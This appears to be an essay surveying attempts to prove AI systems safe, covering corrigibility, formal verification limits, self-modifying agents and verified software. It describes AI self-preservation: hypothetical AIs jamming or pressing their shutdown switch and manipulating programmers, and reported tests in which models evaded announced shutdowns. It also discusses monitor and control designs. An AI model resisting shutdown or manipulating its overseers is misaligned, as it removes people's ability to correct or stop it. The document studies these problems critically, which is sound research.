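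This is a thoughtful description of a goal, but nobody could give it to a proof checker. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI takes in facts about Fred's brain, does "something complicated" and produces Fred's volition. Programmers could replace "something complicated" with any procedure and prove that the AI follows it. Yudkowsky jokingly describes one that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves. A proof that an AI had carried out those wishes could be valid, like the proof about the sorting program that returned an empty list.

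A programmer can catch a bad specification for sorting by trying it on a short list, and Fred can likewise confirm that he wants box B. But Yudkowsky defines long distance as the case where Fred would find his volition incomprehensible, so no one could use Fred's reaction to check whether the AI got it right. Many of the biggest decisions about the future could be equally hard to check.

It is also unclear how to combine different people's wishes. Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority vote, and suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the minority would win whenever it cared more than six times as much. But there is no agreed way to compare the strength of two people's preferences, and another formula could produce a different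 winner.

People might not agree at all, however much they learned. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this and the difficulty of building it as the proposal's two main problems. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. The hunter-gatherer might come to love such puzzles after enough education, but it's hard to say that he wanted this all along. A different education might have given him different interests.

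According to the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it confused a starting procedure for the AI with a description of a nice world to live in. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates the idea more simply, but recommends it only to builders who are extremely confident they can align an AI with a complicated target.

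Yudkowsky wanted to teach the procedure to an AI that was already generally intelligent, and never expected anyone to write it as ordinary code. Teaching might work, but proving that the AI had learned the right procedure would require the definition that the teaching was meant to replace. MIRI expected friendliness to be much harder to specify than computer security because friendliness involves a lot of philosophy, which people are bad at.

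### An AI that accepts correction

If an AI let people correct it, its first set of aims wouldn't have to be perfect. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call such an AI "corrigible" and study a very simple case, an AI with an off switch. The AI should shut down when someone presses the switch. It shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press, and any successor it builds should obey the switch too. Otherwise it should do its job.

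In their model, the AI acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown switch or don't, and the AI acts again. The AI scores the outcome using U_N if they don't press the switch, and U_S, which rewards shutting down, if they do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gets 10 points for normal work and 4 for shutting down, and that its programmers are equally likely to press the shutdown switch or leave it alone. Its expected score is 7. If it can jam the switch and lose only 1 point, it gets 9, so it does. Raising the reward for shutting down to 20 creates the opposite problem, because the AI can now do best by frightening the programmers into pressing the switch. Making both outcomes worth 10 works only until the AI's prospects change, for example if it wins a lottery and would lose more by shutting down.

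Soares and colleagues therefore adjust the reward for each first action a, using an idea from Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors. They add this amount to U_S:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here E is the AI's expected score. With the adjustment, this score is the same whether or not anyone presses the switch. The paper proves that this AI shuts down when told to, and won't give up even a little just to change the chance of a press.

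The same adjustment makes the AI fail the requirement about successors. Suppose the AI is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the off switch takes a little extra effort, which slightly lowers U_N. Leaving this feature out would make a shutdown go terribly, but f fully offsets that loss for the AI. The AI therefore leaves it out, however small the gain in U_N and however dangerous the machines.

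The adjustment can also make the AI press its own switch. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An AI that only watches the coin expects a score of 5. If it builds an arm that presses the switch after tails, the switch stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press rises to 10. The adjustment makes a press worth 10 as well, so the AI builds the arm. A more powerful AI that couldn't reach its own switch might do something destructive whenever it had bad luck, to get people to shut it down.

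"Shut down" is hard to define too. An AI that suddenly stopped controlling the cranes on a building site could hurt someone, while one that first dismantled its half-finished building might need to keep running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open. I think their work still shows the value of writing specifications down, because they discovered that a sensible-looking rule leads to machines nobody can stop before anyone had built such a machine.

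Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets a more positive result by giving the AI five separate goals. In order of importance, they are deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. In a one-step game, the AI can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. Nayebi proves that it will always wait if the gaps between the goals' weights are large enough. Small errors in learning the goals then increase the chance of failure only proportionally.

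This is less impressive than it sounds, because the most important goal rewards the AI for waiting and penalises it for doing anything else. Nayebi also meets the requirement about successors, which the 2015 formula did not meet, by assuming that each new agent inherits the same five goals.

The theorem for longer games applies only to a very short-sighted AI, one that values a reward one step from now at less than a ninth of the same reward today. Let γ be that fraction, and let w be the weight of the fourth goal. The theorem requires a safety margin, which can't be larger than w, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the weights of the first four goals. That total is more than 4w, because the first three goals each weigh more than the fourth. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be less than 1/9, and an AI planning a week's work would need a much higher γ.

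A proof that an AI is corrigible wouldn't prove that it is friendly. Nayebi shows that an AI can meet the off-switch requirements and still do more harm than good. The paper guarantees a benefit only if a vigilant person will switch the AI off whenever that would be better than letting it continue. *0. CAST*, which proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, warns that such an AI would be extremely vulnerable to misuse.

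*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method for modifying any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates. This would be more widely useful than an earlier result about off switches, which assumed that the AI was already trying to serve a person's interests.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that catastrophic resistance to shutdown is as likely as the theorems seem to imply. An AI that cares about people should treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and some of the theorems leave this out. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes an AI that cares about people, which is much of what a proof of friendliness was supposed to establish.

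Thorstad also complains that some safety methods make AI less useful. One such method trains an AI to have no preference about how long it runs. In a simple game where pressing a button extends play from two steps to five, the AI picks the length at random, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the longer game.

Experiments suggest that the wording of instructions matters a lot. Thorstad describes a test of 13 models in which the three most capable avoided an announced shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials so that they could keep solving maths problems. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. This is encouraging for people training an AI, but it makes a specification harder to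 write, because a theorem about obeying requests has to define exactly what counts as a request.

### A list of forbidden effects

In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, people list the effects they want to rule out, and a verifier checks that, if a world model is right, the AI won't cause them. This avoids having to define human good or obedience. The approach suits a power grid, because engineers have good equations for grids and can measure their state. Critics argue that the most serious AI threats are much harder to model.

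Tegmark and Omohundro, for example, want machines that synthesise DNA to refuse anything harmful. A DNA sequence might encode a new virus or do damage when inserted into a person's cells. The critics say that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell of about two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

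A simulation also needs a starting state. When scientists at Google mapped a fragment of a human brain, they covered about a millionth of the whole and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which people still had to correct by hand. Nobody will measure a whole person in that much detail any time soon.

Harm to society is even harder to model. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads anyone depends on where the reader posts it and who sees it there. Banning false statements wouldn't be enough, because even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Harm to other computer systems is hard to model for similar reasons. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its own memory, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database would require a model of every database it might reach.

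Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be complete, meaning that everything in it must be true but it can leave a lot out. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without anyone knowing the exact temperature. A proof can also cover a range of starting states, so nobody has to measure the starting state precisely. And rough models are often good enough. Google DeepMind trained a table tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the bat's soft rubber, and the robot later beat many amateurs.

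One proposed test for viruses is to compare every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no combination lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a body. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The reply deals fairly well with the demand for a whole-body simulation and perfect measurements, but not with the shortage of reliable equations. Somebody would still have to show by experiment that the model of protein binding never misses a dangerous match. The proposed test would also miss flu viruses if it looked only at pairs of proteins, because these viruses get into cells by attaching to a sugar on the surface. It could miss poisons too, since they don't have to infect cells. Biologists can add sugars and poisons to the model because they already know about them, but a proof based on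 the original model wouldn't show that anything was missing.

Supporters accept that their approach is poorly suited to chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and to problems that depend on what particular people decide. They recommend it for uses such as power grids and supply chains, and hope that many narrow systems will eventually handle a wide range of tasks. Their case is persuasive for these bounded jobs, but it leaves out much of what people would want from a friendly general AI, which would have to talk to people and deal with their choices. Many narrow systems running at once could also affect each other in ways that none of their separate models include.

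### When the model leaves something out

Rowhammer, the attack on memory chips that *If Anyone Builds It* uses as an example, defeats a proof that assumes a memory cell keeps its value until a program writes to it. A real chip stores each value as a tiny electric charge, which leaks away, so the chip has to restore it many times a second. Repeatedly accessing the cells on either side can make the charge leak faster, and if too much leaks before the chip next restores it, the value flips. The proof fails because its assumption about memory cells is false, even though each step is valid. Engineers can add a limit on how often programs may access neighbouring cells, and a new proof can take that limit into account, but it still won't cover physical effects that nobody has thought of.

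MIRI describes similar problems in cryptography. Attackers can sometimes work out secrets from a computer's power use or the radiation it gives off, which security proofs usually ignore. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of the RSA encryption system by studying the error messages it returned after failed attempts. Many security proofs also assume that some problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard, although nobody has proved that it is. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Researchers published a new digital signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page security proof, and two years later another team easily broke the scheme. Checking the proof by computer might well have caught the mistake.

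*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* includes a story from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who was asked to check a calculation of the chance that a test bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming said that the arithmetic seemed right, but that he couldn't vouch for the formulas describing oxygen and nitrogen. The man who had asked him replied that he had wanted only the arithmetic checked. A proof checker likewise verifies only the steps of a proof, so someone else has to check that the formulas it starts from are right.

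Errors in the formulas can easily matter more than anything in the proof. Suppose a proof shows that, if the world model is right, an AI has at most a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years, or about 3,650 days, can't exceed the sum of the daily chances, so it is at most 0.37 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits the danger that matters. The proof sets no limit on the risk in that case. If r is the chance of a catastrophe over the ten years when the model is wrong, the overall risk is at most

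0.99 × 0.37 per cent + 0.01 × r.

| Chance of catastrophe if the model is wrong (r) | Most that the modelled dangers can add | Amount that the omission adds | Upper limit on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.36 per cent | 0.10 per cent | 0.46 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.36 per cent | 0.50 per cent | 0.86 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 0.36 per cent | 1.00 per cent | 1.36 per cent |

The omission matters more than everything in the proof once r is above about 36 per cent. A better proof wouldn't help much then. Making the daily limit a thousand times stricter would only cut the worst case from 1.36 per cent to about 1 per cent, whereas halving the chance of an omission would cut it to 0.86 per cent.

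Errors about extreme risks also tend to go in one direction. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* points out that if astronomers predict an asteroid will kill everyone, any mistake about the damage must be an overestimate, because the death toll can't be higher. When a proof puts a risk close to zero, the likely error is an underestimate, because the true risk can't be much lower but could be far higher.

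The 1 per cent figure is invented and may be too optimistic. The same essay cites an editor's comment that most new results in mathematics papers were true, but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. Mathematicians evidently have good instincts about which theorems are true, and this protects them from many bad proofs.

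It would be rash to rely on instinct to judge what a world model has left out. Grid engineers can review past blackouts and count how often their models missed the cause. No such record exists for a superintelligence, so the chance of a fatal omission could be 1 per cent or 30 per cent, and a proof within the model cannot establish which.

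## What logic and computability theory rule out

Some researchers think that even if someone specified friendliness exactly, with a complete world model, it would be mathematically impossible to prove that a general AI meets the specification. They rely on theorems, mostly from the 1930s to the 1950s, about what computers can decide and what can be proved from axioms. The theorems are correct, but most of the arguments that apply them to general AI depend on a further assumption that a designer can often avoid.

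### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran for ever, which is impossible, so H can't exist.

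In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how its code is written. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

The proof shows that a perfect safety checker would solve Turing's problem. Say that a program counts as safe if it runs for ever without producing anything, and let B be some unsafe program. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, write a new program that first runs M on w, throws away the result, and then behaves like B. If M runs for ever, the new program never gets as far as B, so it produces nothing and is safe. If M stops, the new program does whatever B does and is unsafe. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether M stops, which no algorithm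 can do for every M and w. (If producing nothing counts as unsafe, the argument works with a safe program in place of B.)

No single method can give the right answer about every program. But a developer only needs a proof about the program they want to run, as Yudkowsky pointed out with his example of computer chips that perform multiplication.

A checker can also stay reliable by rejecting some safe programs. If it accepts only programs that come with a valid proof of safety, it never accepts one that breaks the specification, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out building it. But in any proof system that proves only true statements, some safe programs have no proof of their safety. Suppose "unsafe" means that the program prints a forbidden word on some input. A computer can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it on more and more inputs until the word appears. If every safe program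 had a proof of safety, the computer could search for a proof at the same time, and one of the two searches would eventually succeed. That would decide safety for every program, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

The order of work matters a lot because a proof may not exist for an AI that has already been built, while a team that writes the program and the proof together will only produce programs that have one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw this conclusion in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They use Rice's theorem to show that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but note that people could still construct provably aligned AIs from a finite set of proven operations. They argue that alignment should come from the architecture rather than from a check on a finished model. They also want a guarantee that the AI always stops after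 finitely many steps, which would make it easier to analyse but wouldn't prevent it from doing serious harm before it stops.

A single neural network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input is hard to verify because, as with any finite machine, there are so many cases to check. Rice's theorem isn't really the obstacle, since such a network always stops.

### Claims that general AI is unverifiable

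Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, concludes that advanced AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe". The paper mentions Rice's theorem, but its main argument is a regress. People can trust a proof only as far as they trust whatever checked it, and that checker needs its own checker, and so on. A checker that verifies itself doesn't help, because a bug could make it wrongly approve itself. The chain usually ends with a person, whose brain nobody can verify.

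The regress does show that nobody can be absolutely certain of a proof, but this applies to all of mathematics, as Yampolskiy accepts. Yampolskiy also concedes at the end that the paper's own argument is only probably correct, and writes that probabilistic verification should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If that's right, the important question is how much assurance a particular AI needs, and the regress doesn't help answer it. MIRI had already stopped promising certainty, and Yampolskiy quotes Muehlhauser to that effect.

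Yampolskiy's argument is weaker when it moves from verifiers to AI. He reasons that because AI can serve as a verifier, and nobody can verify verifiers, nobody can verify AI. By the same reasoning, nobody can verify a 300-line proof checker, even though people can examine one about as thoroughly as they can examine anything.

Yampolskiy also proposes that the more capable a system is, the less anyone can predict, control or verify it. He quotes Gerwin Klein, who works on verified software, as saying that nobody can verify a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour. But a system can be unpredictable in one respect and still have properties that can be proven, as Yudkowsky argued about Deep Blue.

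In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to turn Yampolskiy's idea into theorems. The first main claim is that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". Rice's theorem covers the case of unlimited inputs. For finite computers, Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, where a structure might describe a computer and its surroundings. An algorithm can check one particular finite structure, but in the worst case this would take impractically long, as searching every position in chess would.

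The word "completely" matters because it requires the verifier to approve every safe system. A verifier that requires proofs isn't designed to do that. Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't rule out proofs that cover infinitely many finite cases either. The proof about insertion sort covers lists of every length, and finding it didn't require a list of all statements that hold in every finite case. The worst-case result doesn't rule out such proofs either, because a designer can avoid the worst cases.

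The second main theorem is about self-modification. Call the rule that turns each program into its successor the update rule, and let P be the safety property. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that:

- the successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, and not on its code;
- a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and the update rule leaves it unsafe;
- the update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

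Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether an update will leave its safety status unchanged. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status after the update is a property of a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't. The silent program has it, but the safe program that the update makes unsafe does not.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, and so is no longer general, can have a lasting certificate of safety. This doesn't follow, even in the paper's own example. There, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one for input 0. The updated program can answer at most one input, so it is never safe. It is hard to tell whether the original program was safe, but the conclusion is about programs already known to be safe,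 and it is easy to tell that the update makes those unsafe.

The assumption that the update rule makes some safe program unsafe also excludes the design Yudkowsky wanted. An AI that adopts a new version only after correctly proving it safe never goes from safe to unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem "simply does not apply" if designers restrict the update rule enough, but says the AI would lose some capacity for self-improvement. It would have to pass up any improvement it can't prove safe, but that falls well short of making it narrow.

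The paper also argues that one AI can't reliably supervise another, because the supervisor would have to be as general as the AI it supervises and would then need a supervisor of its own. This seems plausible if the supervisor must judge the other AI's behaviour unaided. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be tiny, because the AI it supervises does the harder work of finding them.

One of the paper's results is that for any verifier that checks only a finite number of inputs, someone can write a program that behaves perfectly on those inputs and badly on all the others. Adding more tests for each new version doesn't fix this. Version 10 can pass tests 0 to 10 and fail test 11, version 11 can pass tests 0 to 11 and fail test 12, and so on. This is an argument for proof, since a proof that works from the code can cover every input.

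*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) looks for a limit on safety verification that comes from the amount of information in an AI's behaviour. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow as a single string x, and writes P(x) to mean that the output complies with the policy.

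The theorem applies to any proof system T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. Once n is large enough, T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If T proved one for n = 1 million, a program could go through T's proofs until it found such a statement, then print the x in it. If describing T and the search takes 10,000 bits and writing down n takes about 20 more, a program of roughly 10,020 bits would print a string whose shortest program is over a million bits long, which is a contradiction.

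Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a given complexity. But the theorem only stops T from proving compliance and high complexity together, and certifying a case requires proving only compliance. For example, if the policy is that a string must end in 0, half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. A random million-digit string that ends in 0 almost certainly has a high complexity that T can't prove, but T can prove that the string complies by checking its last digit.

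Hasan recommends that AI systems instead attach a proof to each output. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with the claimed result, because if T could not prove that an output complies, there would be no proof in T to attach.

### An AI that has to trust its own proofs

Self-modification raises a harder problem, because the AI has to judge its successors itself. Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving, in some proof system T, that the action is safe, and it designs a cleverer successor that will follow the same rule. It can't work out every action the successor will take, because that would require being as clever as the successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which requires that an agent be able to trust a successor by reasoning about its general properties, without predicting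 what it will do.

The AI can prove that its successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To approve the successor, it also needs the following step for every action:

If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

This is disastrous, although it looks harmless because the AI already acts on T's proofs. In a theorem published in 1955, Martin Löb showed that for any proof system T that includes ordinary arithmetic, and any statement φ, if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T proves φ.

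Let φ be the statement "releasing this nerve gas is safe". If T proved that all its own proofs about safety were correct, it would prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove φ, and the AI could release the gas. The same argument applies to any other action. A proof system that proved all its own proofs correct, and not just those about safety, would prove every statement, including 2 + 2 = 5, so its proofs would be worthless.

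To see why the theorem holds, write □φ for "φ is provable in T", and suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. Kurt Gödel found a way to construct sentences that refer to themselves. It gives a sentence S that is equivalent, provably in T, to □S → φ.
2. If S is provable, then so is □S → φ. A proof of S is also something T can verify, so □S is provable too. Together these make φ provable. T is strong enough to reproduce this reasoning, so T proves □S → □φ.
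3. T proves □φ → φ by supposition, so T proves □S → φ.
4. But □S → φ is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. Since T proves S, it also proves □S. From □S and □S → φ, it proves φ.

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but people can still reason about T from outside. If they trust T, they can conclude that an AI will act safely if every version of it acts only on T's proofs, as long as the specification and the world model are right. They could build that rule in and give the AI no way to change it. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is roughly like this, because the AI has no control over the hardware that checks its proofs. An AI with this fixed rule can never replace T with a better proof system. It also has no proof in T that the rule is a good one, which might matter if the AI ever gained the power to remove the rule.

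### Ways round Löb's theorem

An AI can fully trust a proof system weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 generations the successor uses T₀, and the sequence ends. Each AI is also logically weaker than the one that built it, which is odd for self-improvement. These limits may not matter much in practice, because an AI that expected a million changes could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and standard set theory is strong enough to prove all these systems sound.

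In their 2013 paper on "tiling agents", whose design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to avoid the descent. One construction uses an endless series of proof systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each Tₙ trusts the next on condition that the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, every condition holds, and a simple calculation confirms each one. But none of the systems can prove that all the conditions hold, which is enough to block Löb's argument.

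Systems that trust each other in an endless series like this can be consistent, but they can't all be right about ordinary whole numbers. The procrastination paradox shows the problem. An AI has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. It proves that its successor will act only on a proof that somebody will press the button, so it trusts the successor's proof and doesn't press the button itself. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and nobody ever presses the button.

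The paper's other main construction uses an unspecified whole number κ. The AI tries to prove that things will stay safe for κ more steps. T assumes that anything it proves about κ is true of κ − 1. So if a successor proves that things will be safe for κ steps, the AI can rely on κ − 1 of them, and its own step brings the total back to κ. This avoids Löb's theorem because T never assumes that what it proves about κ is true of κ itself. But the guarantee lasts for only a finite, unknown number of steps, so the AI can't use it to establish that something will stay safe for ever.

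Using probabilities is another possible solution. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. In a 2013 draft, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others proved that a system can have nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. If it gives a statement a 70 per cent chance, it can be certain that its own figure lies between 69.9 and 70.1 per cent, or within any narrower range around 70, but not that the figure is exactly 70. This slight imprecision prevents paradoxes. Exact self-knowledge would lead to a contradiction when the system assessed the sentence "this system gives this sentence a probability below 100 per cent". With slightly imprecise self-knowledge, it can give the sentence 100 per cent and be unable to tell that figure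 from one very slightly lower. The proof shows only that suitable probabilities exist, and no computer could calculate them.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is a procedure that a computer can run. It treats each mathematical statement as a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true, and sets a price for every ticket each day. It chooses the prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The procedure also comes to treat its later prices as reliable. Given the information that a ticket would cost more than 80p next year, it would price that ticket at about 80p or more now. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, with no date by which the prices must be good, and the procedure is far too slow for practical use. It also leaves open how an AI should act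 on its beliefs.

Any trust that falls short of certainty brings back the worry about small risks adding up over a million changes.

Demski and colleagues study agents that choose whatever they expect will best achieve their goals, and ask when such an agent would prefer to rewrite itself. The agent never strictly prefers to do so if it chooses its whole plan in advance, covering every situation it might meet, and if results depend only on its outward behaviour. For any plan that involves rewriting itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting, so the two score equally.

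Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that has settled every decision in advance never has to trust a later version of itself. A more realistic agent makes each decision when it arises, and its choices can then work against each other. In one of their examples, an agent chooses a red or green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability q, it expects 10q dollars from green and 5(1 − q) from red, so it chooses red whenever q is below a third. An agent that starts out expecting red can therefore end up with only $5, and would have good reason to rewrite itself. The proof for this more realistic kind of agent assumes that such cases don't arise, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". Even then,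 the agent may only be indifferent about rewriting itself, rather than want to keep its aims.

These results rule out an AI that proves, in its own proof system, that everything that system proves is true, but they don't rule out an AI with provably stable aims. An AI that can build only a million successors, or can never change its proof checker, might be good enough.

### From proof to testing

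Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for an AI that changes itself only after a proof. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises it, the machine searches for a proof that rewriting its code would increase its expected utility, meaning its average score by its own goal, and makes the change once it finds one. The machine may be able to prove directly that a faster way to sort a list is beneficial. But if the benefit depends on trusting proofs that the new version will find later in the same proof system, Löb's theorem is an obstacle. The proof also doesn't show whether the goal is good.

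Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving the AI a tool for testing its code, may help or confuse it depending on how its developers trained it. The researchers therefore replaced proof with testing.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files and the code that connects them. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studies the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. It discards agents that no longer work or can no longer edit code, and keeps the rest, including those that score worse than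 their parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming problems. On SWE-bench, which asks for changes to existing software, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts and use another model to pick the best.

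Two comparisons suggest that the design matters. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains tapered off quickly. When the system always built on the latest working agent, a bad change made later progress harder. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. A Gödel machine would have needed a proof that those steps were worthwhile, and it's hard to imagine such a proof.

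The improvements also carried over to other models. The SWE-bench runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the problems and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23 and 33 per cent.

The Polyglot results also show a weakness of testing. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 problems used during the run, but only 30.7 per cent on the full set. The original agent scored about 14 per cent on both. The highest of many scores tends to be partly luck, so the 50-problem test overstated the improvement. A safety test could overstate safety in the same way, and that error would matter much more.

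The experiment also fell far short of an AI redesigning itself completely, because the agents couldn't retrain the language model or change the process that selected them. They ran in isolated environments with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour. Eighty rounds without an incident is mildly reassuring about agents of that kind, but it is very weak evidence about risks of one in a million. The researchers warn that repeated self-modification could make misalignment worse with each generation if the tests leave out safety.

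Later work has questioned whether the tests measure the right ability. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, found a mismatch between an agent's score on coding problems and its ability to improve itself. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system instead guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. Other researchers have removed some of the original restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes newer systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

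Developers can prove some properties of a system and test others. A self-improving system could test whether a change makes it better at programming, but require a proof that the new version can't write files outside its own folder or alter the program that checks it. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar, an unmodifiable part that evaluates the rest of the system and can halt it. Proofs like these would cover the ordinary software around the language model, but they wouldn't show what goals the model itself has.

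## What has been proved about software and neural networks

When an AI writes a program and proves it correct, the proof covers the program and not the AI. Since 2025, such proofs have come to take far less effort to produce, and AI can now produce them for most small test problems. Proofs about neural networks have improved too, but they still deal with small networks and modest claims, for example that slightly altering a picture won't change how a network labels it.

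### The cost of a verified kernel

The standard example of verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel decides which programs can use which memory and devices, so a bug in it can undermine everything else on the machine. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts seL4 at 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code. Its proof fills roughly 200,000 lines of Isabelle, a proof language, or about 23 lines for every line of C. The original work took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, which helps explain why few companies have tried to verify one.

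The proof compares descriptions of the kernel at different levels of detail. The most abstract description specifies what each request to the kernel should achieve, a more detailed one specifies how, and the C code is what runs. The proof establishes that the C code never does anything the descriptions above it don't allow. People can then use the short abstract description to prove, for example, that a program can't reach memory it has no right to, and the result also holds for the C code. A change to the kernel can break old proofs, so the work is never quite finished.

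Zhang and colleagues tried to automate some of this work. They trained a fairly small language model on about 200,000 steps from the existing seL4 proofs, each with an explanation of what the step achieved. The model proved 52 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of the training data. An earlier attempt with GPT-4 proved 27 per cent, though on a different selection of theorems.

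This is useful, but it is much less than verifying half a kernel. The model received the relevant definitions and helper theorems with each problem, and people had already worked out which theorems the whole proof needed, which takes a lot of skill. The theorems it failed on may also be the ones that take people the longest to prove.

### Programs that AI writes and proves

A more ambitious approach has AI write both the program and its proof, so that people supply only the specification. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the AI can choose a program it knows how to prove correct.

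In November 2025 Tegmark reported that AI succeeded on 82 per cent of such problems in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny does much of the proving automatically, whereas in Lean the author has to supply more of the argument. When people had already written the program and AI only had to supply the proof, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time, up from 68 per cent a year earlier.

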